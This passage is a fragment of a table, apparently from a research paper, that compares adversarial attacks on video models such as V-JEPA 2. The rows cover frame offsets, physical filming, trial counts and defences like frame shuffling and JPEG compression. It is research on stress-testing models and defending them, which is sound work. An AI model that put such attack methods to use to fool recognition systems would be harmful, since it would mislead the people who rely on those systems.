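| Clip start | Every frame position attacked in turn | All 16 offsets | Random shifts in digital tests, sliding window in the room | Pattern constant over time |
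| Filmed with a camera | No | No | Yes | Yes, on V-JEPA 2 only |
| Filming conditions | None | None | Different clothes and positions | Different actions and camera movements |
| Count of physical trials | None | None | Not reported | 348 clips in all, but no count for each success rate |
| Defence | Frame shuffling, in later digital tests | Two checks proposed but not tested | Several, in later digital tests by others | JPEG compression and blur, simulated |
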